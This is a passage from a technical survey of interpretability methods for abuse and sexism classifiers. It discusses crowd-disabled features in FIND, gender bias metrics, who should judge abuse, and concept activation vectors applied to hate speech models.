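Here $f$ is the list of 30 feature values, $W$ holds the weights (one row per class, one column per feature), and $b$ holds a constant for each class. The mask $Q$ has the same shape as $W$, and $\odot$ multiplies the two entry by entry. Every entry of $Q$ starts at 1, and setting column $i$ to zero removes feature $i$ from every class score. The researchers then froze the filters and retrained $W$ and $b$ on the original training texts with the mask in place. Unlike a plain ablation, retraining lets the remaining features get new weights to make up for the missing ones.

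The team first used restaurant reviews to check whether workers could judge features. Workers rated how well each feature's word cloud matched the sentiment that the feature supported, and the researchers ranked the features by average rating. Disabling the ten best-rated features lowered macro-F1 from 0.73 to 0.68, and disabling the best twenty lowered it to 0.60. Disabling the ten worst-rated features raised it to 0.74. So the workers could tell which features were useful, at least for a task on which people mostly agree. The result also depends on the kind of word cloud. For a recurrent network, which needed a different kind, disabling the ten best-rated features made almost no difference.

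### Two measures of gender bias

The next experiment used the method to reduce gender bias, which the researchers measured in two ways. Both measures come from Dixon, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification*, a study by Jigsaw, a Google unit that works on online abuse. The false positive equality difference (FPED) compares the false positive rate on all texts with the rate on texts that mention each group. The false negative equality difference (FNED) does the same for the false negative rate, which is the share of abusive texts that the classifier misses:

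$$\mathrm{FPED}=\sum_{t\in T}\lvert \mathrm{FPR}-\mathrm{FPR}_t\rvert\qquad \mathrm{FNED}=\sum_{t\in T}\lvert \mathrm{FNR}-\mathrm{FNR}_t\rvert$$

In FIND, $T$ contains two groups, male and female, and a text belongs to a group if it contains a word from that group's list. The female list includes "girl", "her" and "wife", and the male list includes "boy", "his" and "dad". Suppose a classifier flags 10% of all harmless texts, 12% of those with a male word and 25% of those with a female word. Its FPED is 0.02 + 0.15 = 0.17.

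Lower is better, but a low value doesn't mean the classifier is good. A classifier that flags every text has a false positive rate of 1 and a false negative rate of 0 for everybody, so it scores zero on both measures.

Both measures also depend on the threshold for flagging a text. If harmless texts about women score 0.4 and other harmless texts score 0.1, FPED is zero with a threshold of 0.5 and well above zero with a threshold of 0.3. *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification* (Borkan, Dixon and colleagues, 2019) therefore proposes five measures that need no threshold. One is the chance that a random harmless comment about a given group gets a lower score than a random toxic comment that is not about that group.

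### Surgeons, nurses and abusive tweets

The researchers trained one set of networks to tell surgeons' biographies from nurses' and another to find abuse in Waseem and Hovy's tweets, with sexist and racist tweets combined into one abusive class. In the first task, networks tend to misclassify women who are surgeons and men who are nurses. In the second, they tend to flag harmless tweets about women. The researchers firmly instructed the crowd workers not to treat gender words as a sign of either class.

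These are averages over three networks per task:

| | Features disabled | Macro-F1 | FPED | FNED |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies, original | 0 | 0.950 | 0.250 | 0.338 |
| Biographies, workers' choices | 11.3 | 0.934 | 0.163 | 0.149 |
| Biographies, one annotator | 12 | 0.933 | 0.118 | 0.085 |
| Tweets, original | 0 | 0.783 | 0.232 | 0.212 |
| Tweets, workers' choices | 12 | 0.770 | 0.303 | 0.220 |
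| Tweets, one annotator | 18 | 0.743 | 0.205 | 0.184 |

On the biographies, the workers' choices more than halved FNED and lowered FPED by a third. On the tweets, the same procedure clearly increased FPED, and FNED rose by less than the variation between networks. The procedure also increased the abuse classifiers' gender bias on Wikitoxic, a collection of Wikipedia comments.

When the researchers looked at the clouds again, they found that the workers had kept many features that responded to phrases both abusive and gendered, such as "these girls are terrible". So the researchers asked one annotator to apply a policy they called "brutal", disabling every feature whose cloud involved gender words, even if it also picked up abuse. This removed 18 of the 30 features. Bias fell on both collections, except that FPED on Wikitoxic stayed close to its starting value. Macro-F1 fell by four points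 on the tweets and one on Wikitoxic.

The improvement on the tweets is weaker than it looks. FPED fell by 0.027 from the original, less than the standard deviation between networks (0.03), and neither bias measure showed a significant improvement over both other versions. The researchers also chose the policy after seeing that the workers' choices had raised the bias. The policy removes features with gender words, and the measures sort texts by gender words, so one would expect the policy to lower the measured bias.

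The paper doesn't test why the workers' choices made things worse, but the retraining step suggests an explanation. Suppose a network has two features. The first, $g$, is 2 for "These girls are terrible" and 1 for "These girls are great", because only half the phrase matches. The second, $s$, is 1 for tweets about football. The score for "abusive" is $g+s-1.5$.

A tweet about football that calls some girls terrible scores 1.5, which is a probability of 0.82. "These girls are great", in a tweet on another topic, scores −0.5, a probability of 0.38. The workers rightly say that football has nothing to do with abuse, so the researchers mask $s$, which lowers the first tweet's score to 0.5. Retraining can compensate by doubling the weight on $g$, especially if the training data contain few harmless tweets about girls. The first tweet then gets a probability of 0.92, but "These girls are great"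 gets 0.62 and becomes a false positive, so the classifier is more biased than before even though each individual judgement was sensible.

### "These girls are terrible"

The workers answered the question they were asked about the gendered features, even if their answers look wrong. Their instructions were to ignore the word "girls", which leaves "terrible", and that looks more like abuse than like the absence of abuse.

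The biographies don't raise this problem, because being a woman is not part of being a nurse. A feature that responds to "she" is therefore a source of bias in that task, whatever a person's other views. Features for phrases like "she supervises nursing students" combine gender with evidence of the occupation, and the workers kept most of them. In sexism, however, being about women is part of the category.

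Some questions about the feature can be answered without relying on anyone's view of sexism. As with "girls can't cook", one can swap single words in "these girls are terrible" and see whether "these boys are terrible" or "these girls are great" scores as high. The word cloud can't show this, because it includes only phrases that people wrote, and the training data may not contain any about boys being terrible.

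Suppose the filter passes every test and responds only when somebody calls women or girls terrible. Is its response evidence of abuse?

Bazaid and Zubiaga told their annotators that sexism can target women as a group or an individual woman "because she is a woman". Under this definition, the sentence is clearly sexist if the speaker means that girls as such are terrible. It presumably isn't if "these girls" are two contestants on a cooking show and the complaint is about their soup. A four-word filter gives the sentence the same score in both cases, so the feature responds to criticism of women whether or not it is sexist, and a classifier that relies on it will flag ordinary reviews of female cooks, singers and politicians.

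Someone could also hold that the soup makes no difference, because women in public get so much contempt that a platform should count any more of it as part of the abuse. On this view, the feature detects what it should. Someone else could accept the same facts about the filter but object that this view exempts women from criticism. The two disagree about what abuse of women is, and a complete list of the filter's scores wouldn't resolve that.

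So the workers' votes can't settle whether the feature is one for abuse. They can show how ten people would apply the word "abusive" to a cloud of phrases. The annotator's policy doesn't settle this either, because it requires no opinion about abuse. A program with a list of gender words could have carried out most of the policy.

### Can held-out data decide?

Perhaps nobody needs to argue about what the feature means. One could test the classifier with and without it on texts that weren't used in training, and keep whichever version does better.

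FIND's third experiment supports this. Networks trained to tell atheist from Christian newsgroup posts had learned to rely on people's names, such as Keith and Schneider. The workers' choices disabled about 14 of the 30 features. Macro-F1 then fell from 0.85 to 0.83 on other newsgroup posts, but rose from 0.73 to 0.80 on web pages about religion. Testing on the web pages could therefore settle whether "Keith" is a sign of atheism without any discussion of what atheism is.

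But this worked because both sides would accept the labels on the web pages. With abuse, the labels are part of what people dispute, and both bias measures depend on them. Suppose 200 tweets mention women, and annotators labelled 100 of them harmless and 100 abusive. The classifier flags 20 of the harmless tweets and 80 of the abusive ones, so its false positive rate for women is 20%. New raters then decide that 60 of the abusive tweets aren't abusive, including 48 that the classifier flagged. The false positive rate rises to 68 out of 160, or 42.5%, although the classifier hasn't changed. Samory and colleagues' raters made a similar change to real labels, rejecting most of the sexist labels that they rechecked in Waseem and Hovy's data.

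Borkan and colleagues acknowledge that their measures assume reliable labels and that this "doesn't hold in all use cases". One of their remedies is a test set of artificial sentences, which Dixon and colleagues had built by inserting the names of groups into templates. "I am a [group] person, ask me anything" is labelled non-toxic, while "[group] people are gross and universally terrible" is labelled toxic, whichever group is inserted. These labels are reliable because whoever wrote the templates also decided which ones were toxic. By the second template's standard, a classifier should detect when somebody calls a whole group terrible, but the brutal policy disabled features for similar phrases.

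Dixon and colleagues specify "unintended" bias because every classifier is meant to have a bias. A toxicity classifier, for example, should give toxic comments higher scores. A difference between groups counts as unintended bias only if the designers didn't want it. This definition is reasonable, but using the measure means accepting the designers' view of the task.

Metrics on held-out data can also conflict. On the tweets, the original network has the higher macro-F1, but the network after the brutal policy has the lower FPED. Someone has to decide how much accuracy to give up for more equal error rates. FNED makes this decision harder, because the gap between groups can shrink even when the classifier misses more abuse of every group. Here FNED fell while the F1 score for the abusive class dropped from 0.68 to 0.61.

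The bias measures still aren't arbitrary, because hardly anyone would reject the norm behind FPED, that harmless texts about women shouldn't get flagged more often than other harmless texts. People who disagree about "these girls are terrible" can agree that "Her dad is picking the girls up at four" is harmless, and a classifier that flags it is wrong by both their standards. Held-out results on a test set made only of such sentences could show that the workers' choices had done damage. But they couldn't settle what to do with the feature, because the classifier may need it to catch abuse that one side cares about.

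### Explaining a model and interpreting its output

Humanities scholars distinguish explanation from interpretation, and Dobson (2021), in *Interpretable Outputs*, objects to treating them as the same thing. An explanation can succeed without resolving the ambiguities in the data, while an interpretation starts from evidence, such as a passage of text, and is often about those ambiguities. Whether readers should accept an interpretation depends partly on its warrant, the philosopher Stephen Toulmin's term for the usually unstated assumption that connects the evidence to the claim. Dobson wants researchers to state their warrants, and to publish the weights and probabilities behind a classification as well as its accuracy, so that readers can judge whether the evidence supports the claim.

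An explanation of the feature in FIND would list the phrases that activate it, its weight for each class, and the effect of masking it, all of which anyone with the network can check. "This feature detects abuse of women" is an interpretation, which relies on the word cloud as evidence and on a warrant something like "calling girls terrible is abusive".

FIND recorded the workers' answers but not their reasons. One worker may have chosen "abusive" because the phrases insult women, and another because "terrible" is a harsh word. Their votes count the same, although they would disagree about whether "these meals are terrible" is abusive. The word cloud also leaves out the rest of each tweet, which a careful reader would want to see first. Asking workers for one sentence of reasoning and showing them a few whole tweets would have cost more, but it would have shown whether workers who gave the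 same answer had the same reasons.

Computer scientists give "interpretable" and "explainable" their own meanings, which causes some confusion. Berry (2023), in *Tracing "Toxicity" Through Code*, describes their usage: people can read an interpretable system directly, while an explainable system comes with a second program that describes the first. Berry argues that understanding code requires both an account of its mechanism and a close reading of it as a text.

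Berry's example is a Google tool for comparing two toxicity classifiers, one of them adjusted to reduce bias. In the tool's code, toxicity is a column of zeros and ones. The documentation for Jigsaw's Perspective defines a toxic comment as a rude, disrespectful or unreasonable one that is likely to make someone leave a discussion. Between three and ten crowd workers judge each comment, and the training label is the share of them who called it toxic. A comment that scores 0.9 is therefore more likely to strike readers as toxic than one that scores 0.7, but it isn't necessarily more toxic. Users of the tool can't see that its numbers came from crowd workers' votes.

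Berry asks "who debiases the debiasers?" In FIND, it was one annotator following a rule that the researchers had written.

### Who should judge?

Several recent studies compare groups of people who might do better than crowd workers. The judges in these studies assessed texts rather than learned features, but both tasks require deciding what counts as abuse, which is the judgement that caused trouble in FIND.

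The people targeted by abuse have an obvious claim to decide which features belong to it. In *ModelCitizens* (Suvarna, Chance and colleagues, 2025), 828 people in the United States rated posts about eight groups, including women. Three members of the group and three outsiders rated each post, and the two sides disagreed on 27.5% of posts. Outsiders rated posts about Asian people as less toxic than Asian raters did, but rated posts about women as more toxic than women did. If the same holds for word clouds, a panel of women might have kept fewer of FIND's gendered features than a panel of men.

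Suvarna and colleagues conclude that the group's own ratings should be the standard. Part of their evidence is that a language model trained on those ratings reached 75.2% accuracy, against 72.3% with outsiders' ratings and 74.9% with both combined. But the test labels also came from members of the groups, so this mainly shows that training and testing on the same people's judgements helps. And the difference between 75.2% and 74.9% is two posts out of 669. A better argument for asking the people affected is that they bear the consequences of the classifier's mistakes and know things about the abuse that outsiders don't.

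Even members of the targeted group disagree with one another. In *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)*, Chance, Pattichis and colleagues (2026) asked members of three communities about tweets containing slurs that some members have reclaimed. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance agreement, was 0.21 for the b-word, which women judged, 0.15 for the slurs against gay people and 0.06 for those against Black people. With only 21 untrained annotators, the exact values mean little. But the annotators were recruited through networks of AI researchers, which should have made them more alike than members of these communities in general.

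Experts can also bring a wider definition. For *BiaSWE* (2025), a Swedish dataset, seven experts from universities and civil society helped rewrite the definition of misogyny. Their version includes the idea that women need protection, so the sentence about men protecting women counts as misogyny. It is hard to say whether this definition reflects expertise or one side of the dispute. The "experts" may also just be the researchers. In *Understanding and Analyzing Inappropriately Targeting Language in Online Discourse* (2025), the three experts who provided a check on the crowd's labels were the paper's authors.

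Differences between individuals can be larger than any of these. *Learning Sexism Detection Using Multi-Agent Perspectivist Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that 348 annotators of English tweets in the EXIST competition answered "sexist" at rates ranging from 10.5% to 93%. Each group of six annotators had its own set of about 57 tweets, so part of the range comes from the tweets. Still, a single annotator who was free to choose might have disabled nearly all of FIND's gendered features or almost none. The brutal policy avoided this by leaving most of the decision to whoever wrote the policy.

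*Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) recommends annotators from the targeted communities, but warns that repeated exposure to slurs and threats harms them, and that it is unclear who may speak for a community. It recommends at least fair pay, content warnings and mental-health support. Word clouds might reduce the exposure, since 30 clouds take less reading than 10,000 tweets. That advantage shrinks with larger models. Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues note that a standard BERT has 768 features before its last layer. Researchers have since had people remove features from sparse autoencoders, which can have many thousands.

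*ALTO* (Zhang, Nyagwencha and colleagues, 2026), a study of abuse in Arabic, French and Swahili, combined several of these approaches. The researchers worked with civil society organisations in Jordan, Kenya and French-speaking West Africa. For each language, two female native speakers labelled the texts, and an expert settled their disagreements. Agreement on the main types of abuse was moderate, with alphas between 0.47 and 0.54. After each of the first two batches, the researchers met the annotators to discuss disputed cases. They decided, for example, that posts aiming female slurs at men were gendered but were not gender-based violence unless the slur was bad enough to distress women who read it. The researchers then changed the guidelines and had the earlier texts labelled again.

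A similar group could discuss "these girls are terrible" and might agree that it counts as abuse only when the speaker condemns the girls for being girls. They would then have a stated rule, which ten separate votes can't provide. But they couldn't apply it with FIND, which only lets them keep or disable a feature. The filter processes only those four words, and the speaker's reason for condemning the girls is elsewhere in the conversation.

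## Testing abuse classifiers for a concept the researcher supplies

In FIND, people interpreted features that a network had already learned. A researcher can also start from a concept, collect examples of it, and measure how a classifier responds. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues developed this method for image classifiers in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (2017). In their standard example, the researcher tests whether a network relies on stripes to recognise zebras.

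### Turning examples into a direction

The method has five steps:

1. Collect examples of the concept, and random examples for comparison. For some concepts, Kim and colleagues used only 30 images from a search engine.
2. Run both sets through the classifier and record the activations at one layer.
3. Find the direction that leads from the random examples to the concept examples. One way is to train a linear classifier to separate the two sets and take the direction perpendicular to its boundary. A simpler way is to subtract the average of the random activations from the average of the concept activations. Either result is called a concept activation vector.
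4. Take a new collection of texts. For each one, calculate whether the score for a class, such as "abusive", rises when the activations move slightly in that direction.
5. Repeat with other samples, and compare the results with those for vectors made from random examples alone.

Let $f(x)$ be the activations for text $x$ at the chosen layer, let $h$ turn those activations into the raw score for the class, and let $v$ be the concept activation vector. The slope for one text, and two ways of summarising the slopes over a collection $X$, are:

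$$S(x)=\nabla h(f(x))\cdot v$$

$$\text{direction}=\frac{\#\{x\in X: S(x)>0\}}{\#X}\qquad \text{magnitude}=\frac{1}{\#X}\sum_{x\in X,\;S(x)>0}S(x)$$

The direction score is the share of texts for which a small step towards the concept raises the class score. The magnitude score also accounts for how steeply the class score rises. Kim and colleagues used only the direction score, and a later study of abuse classifiers introduced the magnitude score.

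In the hand-made classifier, the activations are (1, 0) for the insult and (0, 0) for the neutral mention, so the vector for insults is (1, 0). The raw score, $4h_1+0\cdot h_2-2$, has a slope of 4 in that direction for every text, so the direction score is 1 and the magnitude score is 4. For the stereotype about protecting women, the vector is (0, 1) and both scores are 0, even though a probe could easily detect the stereotype.

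Schnoor, Said and colleagues (2026), in *α-TCAV*, use the accuracy of the linear classifier in step 3 to test whether a concept is decodable, and the slopes to test whether the model uses it. *Bias Analysis of L2 Speaking Assessment Systems Using Concept Activation Vectors* (2026) examines systems that grade spoken English, and counts a speaker's gender or first language as a possible source of bias only if it passes both tests.

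### Pandemic abuse and older classifiers

During the COVID-19 pandemic, abuse of Asian people included words such as "chinavirus" that were not in the training data of existing classifiers. In *Improving Generalizability in Implicitly Abusive Language Detection with Concept Activation Vectors*, Nejadgholi, Fraser and Kiritchenko (2022) trained two RoBERTa classifiers on general collections from before the pandemic, one on Wikipedia comments and the other on tweets. They tested both on two sets of pandemic tweets.

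They also sorted abusive tweets from both sets by hand into explicit and implicit abuse. They counted a tweet as explicit if it contained profanity, an insult or rudeness that readers could recognise as abusive without knowing about the pandemic. They counted all other abusive tweets as implicit, including "it is not covid 19 but wuhanvirus". In one set, 85% of the abuse was explicit, compared with 8% in a sample from the other.

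The table gives each classifier's F1 score for the abusive class and its AUC, the chance that a random abusive tweet gets a higher score than a random harmless one. The last row shows a classifier that flags every tweet, for comparison.

| Training data | F1, mostly explicit set | F1, mostly implicit set | AUC, mostly explicit set | AUC, mostly implicit set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia comments | 0.69 | 0.27 | 0.74 | 0.64 |
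| General tweets | 0.65 | 0.29 | 0.73 | 0.69 |
| (Flags everything) | 0.60 | 0.32 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The F1 scores exaggerate how much harder implicit abuse was for both classifiers. Abuse makes up 43% of the mostly explicit set and 19% of the other, and a lower share of abuse tends to lower F1 even when a classifier ranks tweets equally well. AUC doesn't depend on that share, and it falls by only 0.10 for one classifier and 0.04 for the other.

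To test the classifiers for each concept, the researchers chose 100 example tweets and averaged the activations of five at a time, making 1,000 vectors. They then calculated slopes for 2,000 random tweets. They had tried training a linear classifier to find the direction, but the results depended so much on the choice of random tweets that nobody could have reproduced them. These are the mean direction scores:

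| Training data | Explicit anti-Asian abuse | Implicit abuse, mostly implicit set | Implicit abuse, mostly explicit set | General hate | Random tweets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia comments | 0.96 | 0.00 | 0.32 | 0.75 | 0.00 |
| General tweets | 0.92 | 0.00 | 0.19 | 0.60 | 0.00 |
| Pandemic tweets, mostly implicit set | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.70 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The general classifiers responded to explicit abuse of Asian people but hardly at all to implicit abuse. Nejadgholi and colleagues conclude that the direction scores can explain why the classifiers did better on one test set than the other.

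This explanation nearly restates the result. Each vector is an average of the activations from which the classifier computes its output. If the classifier treats implicit abuse like ordinary tweets, the average for implicit abuse will be close to the average for ordinary tweets, and a step towards it won't raise the score. Running the 100 examples through the classifier and counting how many it flagged would probably have shown much the same thing. The test is still useful as a warning because it needs 100 examples rather than thousands of labelled ones.

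A classifier can perform relatively well on implicit abuse despite a low direction score. One trained on the small, mostly explicit pandemic set had an F1 of 0.62 and an AUC of 0.86 on the mostly implicit set, far better than the general classifiers. Yet its direction score for implicit abuse was only 0.35, which the researchers count as no sensitivity. The two pandemic sets shared half of the 100 most common words in their abusive tweets, and about a third of these shared words concerned the pandemic, so familiar vocabulary probably helped the classifier a good deal.

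Readers could also dispute whether all of the "implicit abuse" was abuse. The annotators of the mostly implicit set had to distinguish hostility towards an East Asian "entity", which could be a country, from criticism of one. The general classifiers missed "the chinavirus is a biological attack initiated by china", which some readers would call racist and others would call a false accusation against a government. A vector made from such examples reflects the annotators' judgments about which statements count as abuse.

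### Choosing tweets for retraining

Nejadgholi and colleagues adapted the direction score to choose new training data. To measure how explicit a tweet was, they averaged its activations with those of two explicitly abusive tweets, calculated the direction score of the result, and repeated this with other pairs. The score stays near 1 if the new tweet is explicit, because the average still points towards abuse, and falls if the tweet is implicit, because it pulls the average away from that direction.

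The researchers scored 16,000 tweets from the mostly implicit collection and added those with the lowest scores to the Wikipedia training data. Adding 3,000 of these tweets raised F1 on the mostly implicit test set from 0.27 to 0.61 and did not change performance on Wikipedia comments. Adding the tweets the classifier was least confident about instead raised F1 to 0.54 at best, and adding all 16,000 raised it to 0.58.

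The gain is large, but it is unclear how much of it is due to the score, because the published comparison doesn't include 3,000 tweets picked at random. Random tweets might also have helped a classifier that had not been trained on any tweets about the pandemic. A low score doesn't identify implicit abuse, since a harmless tweet also pulls the average away from abuse, and the classifier still needed annotators' labels. The researchers also used the test set to pick the best of six sizes, which slightly inflates the result.

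A classifier's activations can contain more information about implicit abuse than its output does. In *HatePrototypes*, Proskurina, Carpentier and Velcin (2025) averaged the activations of hateful texts and of harmless ones, then labelled each new text by the closer average. A BERT classifier trained on the mostly explicit HateXplain posts had a macro-F1 of only 0.43 on a collection of implied stereotypes. Applying their method to the same network, with averages from 500 examples of each class in that collection, raised the score to 0.71. On another collection of implicit hate, the gain was three points. Part of the larger gain may have come from a better threshold, because 68% of the texts in the stereotype collection were hateful, far more than in most collections. The survey *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (2026) reports that implicit abuse remains a significant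 challenge for newer models too.

### Is a negative word enough?

Classifiers can also respond too strongly to a concept. In *Concept-Based Explanations to Test for False Causal Relationships*, Nejadgholi, Kiritchenko and colleagues (2023) tested whether three classifiers treated negative emotion about a group as sufficient for abuse. A concept is sufficient across a dataset if every text that contains it gets the label. (In the earlier example, "women" was sufficient only for the prediction on "I hate women".) A classifier that treats negative emotion as sufficient will flag texts in which people describe discrimination against their own group, because these texts often contain words for anger and disgust.

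The researchers first built a challenge set of 280 sentences from HateCheck, a published collection of test sentences. Half were hateful, such as "[group] are disgusting", and half objected to such remarks, as in "You have to stop calling [group] disgusting". The objections raise the same problem as the report about the boss.

They plotted each classifier's accuracy against the threshold for flagging a sentence, and subtracted the area under the curve from 1. On a balanced set, accuracy at a threshold $t$ is half the share of hateful sentences that score at least $t$, plus half the share of harmless ones that score below it. Averaging over all thresholds from 0 to 1 turns these shares into mean probabilities, so the result simplifies to:

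$$\text{false sufficiency}=\tfrac12-\tfrac12\bigl(\bar p_{\text{hateful}}-\bar p_{\text{harmless}}\bigr)$$

A score of 0.50 therefore means that the classifier gave both kinds of sentence the same average probability. A classifier that flagged nothing would get that score, but these classifiers gave most sentences of both kinds high probabilities.

For the concept vectors, the researchers wrote sentences of the form "[group] are [word]". The seven groups included women, and the words came from lists for anger and disgust. This time the researchers trained linear classifiers to find the direction. The table lists each abuse classifier under the name of its training data, and the figures in brackets are for random concepts.

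| Classifier | Challenge set | Direction | Magnitude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Civil Comments | 0.41 | 0.67 (0.5) | 0.05 (0.00) |
| Jigsaw | 0.40 | 1.00 (0.7) | 0.04 (0.05) |
| TweetEval | 0.50 | 1.00 (0.7) | 0.15 (0.01) |

By the formula, the average gap between hateful and harmless sentences was 18 percentage points for Civil Comments, 20 for Jigsaw and about zero for TweetEval. TweetEval also had by far the highest magnitude score. Its direction score was 1.00, but so was Jigsaw's, so direction alone couldn't have singled it out. The concept pushed both classifiers towards "abusive", but it pushed TweetEval much harder, and detecting that difference is the main argument for measuring magnitude.

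### How far do the tests agree?

With three classifiers, two unrelated tests would agree on the worst one a third of the time by chance. The researchers therefore repeated the comparison for each of four emotions, using a new challenge set with groups such as doctors, teachers and Canadians. Each cell below gives the challenge-set score followed by the magnitude score.

| Classifier | Disgust | Anger | Sadness | Fear |
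|---|---|---|---|---|
| Civil Comments | 0.13 / 0.05 | 0.35 / 0.02 | 0.19 / 0.02 | 0.25 / 0.01 |
| Jigsaw | 0.08 / 0.08 | 0.28 / 0.05 | 0.14 / 0.03 | 0.22 / 0.05 |
| TweetEval | 0.36 / 0.20 | 0.36 / 0.17 | 0.35 / 0.11 | 0.35 / 0.13 |

TweetEval has the highest score on both tests for every emotion. Civil Comments does worse than Jigsaw on all four challenge sets and has the lower magnitude score each time. For both of these classifiers, however, disgust has the highest magnitude score of the four emotions but the lowest challenge-set score.

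One likely reason is that a strong response to the concept can be correct. "They are disgusting" is often abusive when "they" are people, so a good classifier should react to it. A classifier overreacts if it also flags "You have to stop calling them disgusting", but the concept examples contain no such sentences. The magnitude score measures how strongly the concept influences the classifier's prediction, but only the challenge set tests whether context can offset that influence.

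Comparing magnitudes also assumes that the classifiers' raw scores are on similar scales. If the hand-made classifier computed $8h_1-4$ instead of $4h_1-2$, it would flag the same texts at a threshold of 0.5, but its magnitude score for insults would double. Comparing each classifier with its own random vectors helps correct for differences in scale. Nejadgholi and colleagues say the scores are useful only for comparing classifiers, so a magnitude of 0.15 means little by itself.

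### Two definitions of sexism

Suppose two researchers test whether the same classifier uses the concept of sexism. One thinks of sexism as hostility and collects only insults. The other follows Glick and Fiske and collects equal numbers of insults and stereotypes about protecting women. They could draw both sets from *Two Centuries of Sexism in British Parliament*, which flags hostile and benevolent sexism separately.

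Suppose also that the hand-made classifier is changed so that protective language lowers its score, as could happen if "protected" appeared mostly in friendly training texts. Its raw score is now $4h_1-5h_2-2$. The researcher with only insults gets the vector (1, 0), a slope of 4 and a direction score of 1, and concludes that the classifier uses sexism as evidence. The other researcher gets (0.5, 0.5), a slope of −0.5 and a direction score of 0, and concludes that it doesn't. Both calculated correctly, but they reached different conclusions because they used the word "sexism" for different sets of examples.

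Even people who accept the wider definition would have to decide how many examples of each kind to include. If a share $p$ of the examples are stereotypes, the slope is $4-9p$. With 44 stereotypes in a set of 100, the slope is 0.04 and the direction score is 1. With 45, the slope is −0.05 and the direction score is 0. Schnoor and colleagues consider such jumps a basic flaw of the direction score and replace it with a smooth function that scores a slope near zero as about half. Both mixtures would then score about half, but that wouldn't show which mixture represents sexism.

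Nejadgholi, Balkır and colleagues (2022) found something similar with a real toxicity classifier. In *Towards Procedural Fairness*, they added sentences such as "They are terrible" to random tweets. Sentences with moderately negative adjectives raised the probability of "toxic" by 0.12 on average and had a direction score of 0.47. A mixture of very negative and very positive adjectives raised the probability by almost as much, 0.11, but had a direction score of only 0.01.

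The researchers count this as a strength, because it shows that the method responds only to coherent concepts. That is reasonable for sentiment, where few people need a concept that covers "terrible" and "wonderful" but nothing in between. But the wider definition of sexism deliberately combines attitudes that evaluate women in opposite ways. A near-zero direction score for this definition could mean that the classifier ignores both forms of sexism, or that one form raises its output and the other lowers it. Testing each form separately would distinguish these cases.

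Some findings from the same study don't depend on anyone's definition. The classifier's "toxicity" score responded to negative adjectives about women and not to neutral or positive ones, as one would hope. But it responded even to very positive adjectives about Black people, Muslims and gay people, so "Black people are wonderful" would tend to raise the score. The "identity attack" score was sensitive to neutral descriptions of women.

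### What else a vector contains

The comparison examples matter as much as the concept examples. In the hand-made classifier, the insult's word vectors sum to (1, 2, 0). Compared with texts whose words are all (0, 0, 0), the insult yields (1, 2, 0), which combines "women" with "stupid". Compared with harmless sentences about women, it yields (0, 2, 0), the same vector that insults about films would yield. A researcher could call either vector "hostile sexism".

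*Explaining Explainability* (2024) calls a vector entangled when it also represents a concept other than the one it is named for. Nicolson, Schut and colleagues found such vectors in image networks, and in a skin-cancer classifier the choice of comparison images substantially changed what a vector represented. They recommend checking related concepts against each other. For sexism, researchers would at least have to check whether the vector also separates harmless sentences about women from harmless sentences about men.

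Wenkmann and Garreau (2025), in *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors*, warn that the direction score could also change by chance, from 0.7 in one run to 0.5 in the next, because the random examples changed. Using ten times as many random examples cuts the variance of the vector by about a factor of ten, but it doesn't always steady the direction score, because slopes close to zero can keep changing sign for some texts. Averaging over many runs helps, but it can't correct a bias in how the researcher chose the concept examples.

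### Do social attributes have a direction?

Using a single vector to represent a concept also means assuming that the concept lies in a fixed direction. Schröder, Vaquet and Hammer tested this assumption in *Linearity of Sensitive Concepts in Language Models* (2026) for attributes such as gender, ethnicity and dialect. On eight datasets, they trained a linear classifier and a small neural network to recognise these attributes from the activations of many language models. The linear classifier did better overall, but only by a negligible 0.079 standard deviations. The neural network did better in some cases, such as on the Jigsaw comments and with the model Llama-3.2-1B.

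A linear classifier can match a neural network because both do badly. Linear classifiers were scored by the area under the precision-recall curve, which is 1 for a perfect classifier and roughly the share of positive examples for random guessing. They scored between 0.97 and 1.00 on biographies, whose gender labels came from pronouns. On posts labelled for the groups they attacked, average scores ranged from 0.08 to 0.31. Some groups are rare in the data, which lowers the scores. Still, identifying the group a post attacks is presumably easier than judging whether the post is sexist.

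Vectors from one collection also worked poorly on others. In *Evaluating Concept Discovery Methods for Sensitive Attributes in Language Models* (2025), Schröder, Schulz and Hammer found that concept activation vectors identified gender in the biographies with an F1 of 0.91 when the vectors came from the same collection, but 0.45 when they came from others. On the Jigsaw comments, F1 for several attributes fell from 0.38 to 0.23. The researchers concluded that none of the methods they tried was convincing without further work.

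Two vectors for the same concept can differ. *Rhetorical Questions in LLM Representations* (2026) compares directions for rhetorical questions learned from two datasets. Their cosine similarity was mostly between 0.2 and 0.4, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular. Yet each direction ranked the other dataset's questions fairly well, with an AUC of 0.7 to 0.8. So if two teams get different vectors for sexism, they may have defined it differently or collected their examples from different websites.

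### When the score is zero

A classifier can rely on a concept and still have a direction score of zero. In the original hand-made classifier, the vector for insulting words is (0, 2, 0) in the layer where the program adds up the word vectors. The sentence about the women at the bus stop is (1, 0, 0) in that layer, so $h_1=\max(0,\,1+0-2)=0$. After a small step in the direction of (0, 2, 0), $h_1$ is still 0. The slope is therefore zero, and so are the direction and magnitude scores for any collection of such sentences. But adding the full vector turns (1, 0, 0) into (1, 2, 0), which is the insult's vector, and raises the probability from 0.12 to 0.88.

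In the next layer of the same classifier, the vector for insults had a direction score of 1. Functions inside a transformer are mostly smoother than this one, so exact zeros should be rarer, but the effect of a small step can still be a poor predictor of the effect of a large one. Adding whole sentences to a text, as in the study of sentiment, is a useful check.

Nejadgholi and colleagues warn that failing to find a false relationship doesn't show that a classifier is free of flaws. Their concepts covered negative words that describe a group, and they leave the emotions that writers express about themselves to future work. So a classifier that passed all of these tests might still flag a woman's complaint that she is furious about her boss's remark.

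## Sparse autoencoders applied to toxicity and hate speech classification

A concept activation vector can only test for a concept that a researcher has already thought of. To find out what a network has learned without guessing first, a researcher could look at the texts that activate each neuron (a single unit of the network). FIND did something like this with 30 convolutional filters. In larger networks, most researchers gave up on this because many neurons seemed to respond to several unrelated things. The standard example, which Anthropic (2023) repeats, is a neuron in an image classifier that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars.

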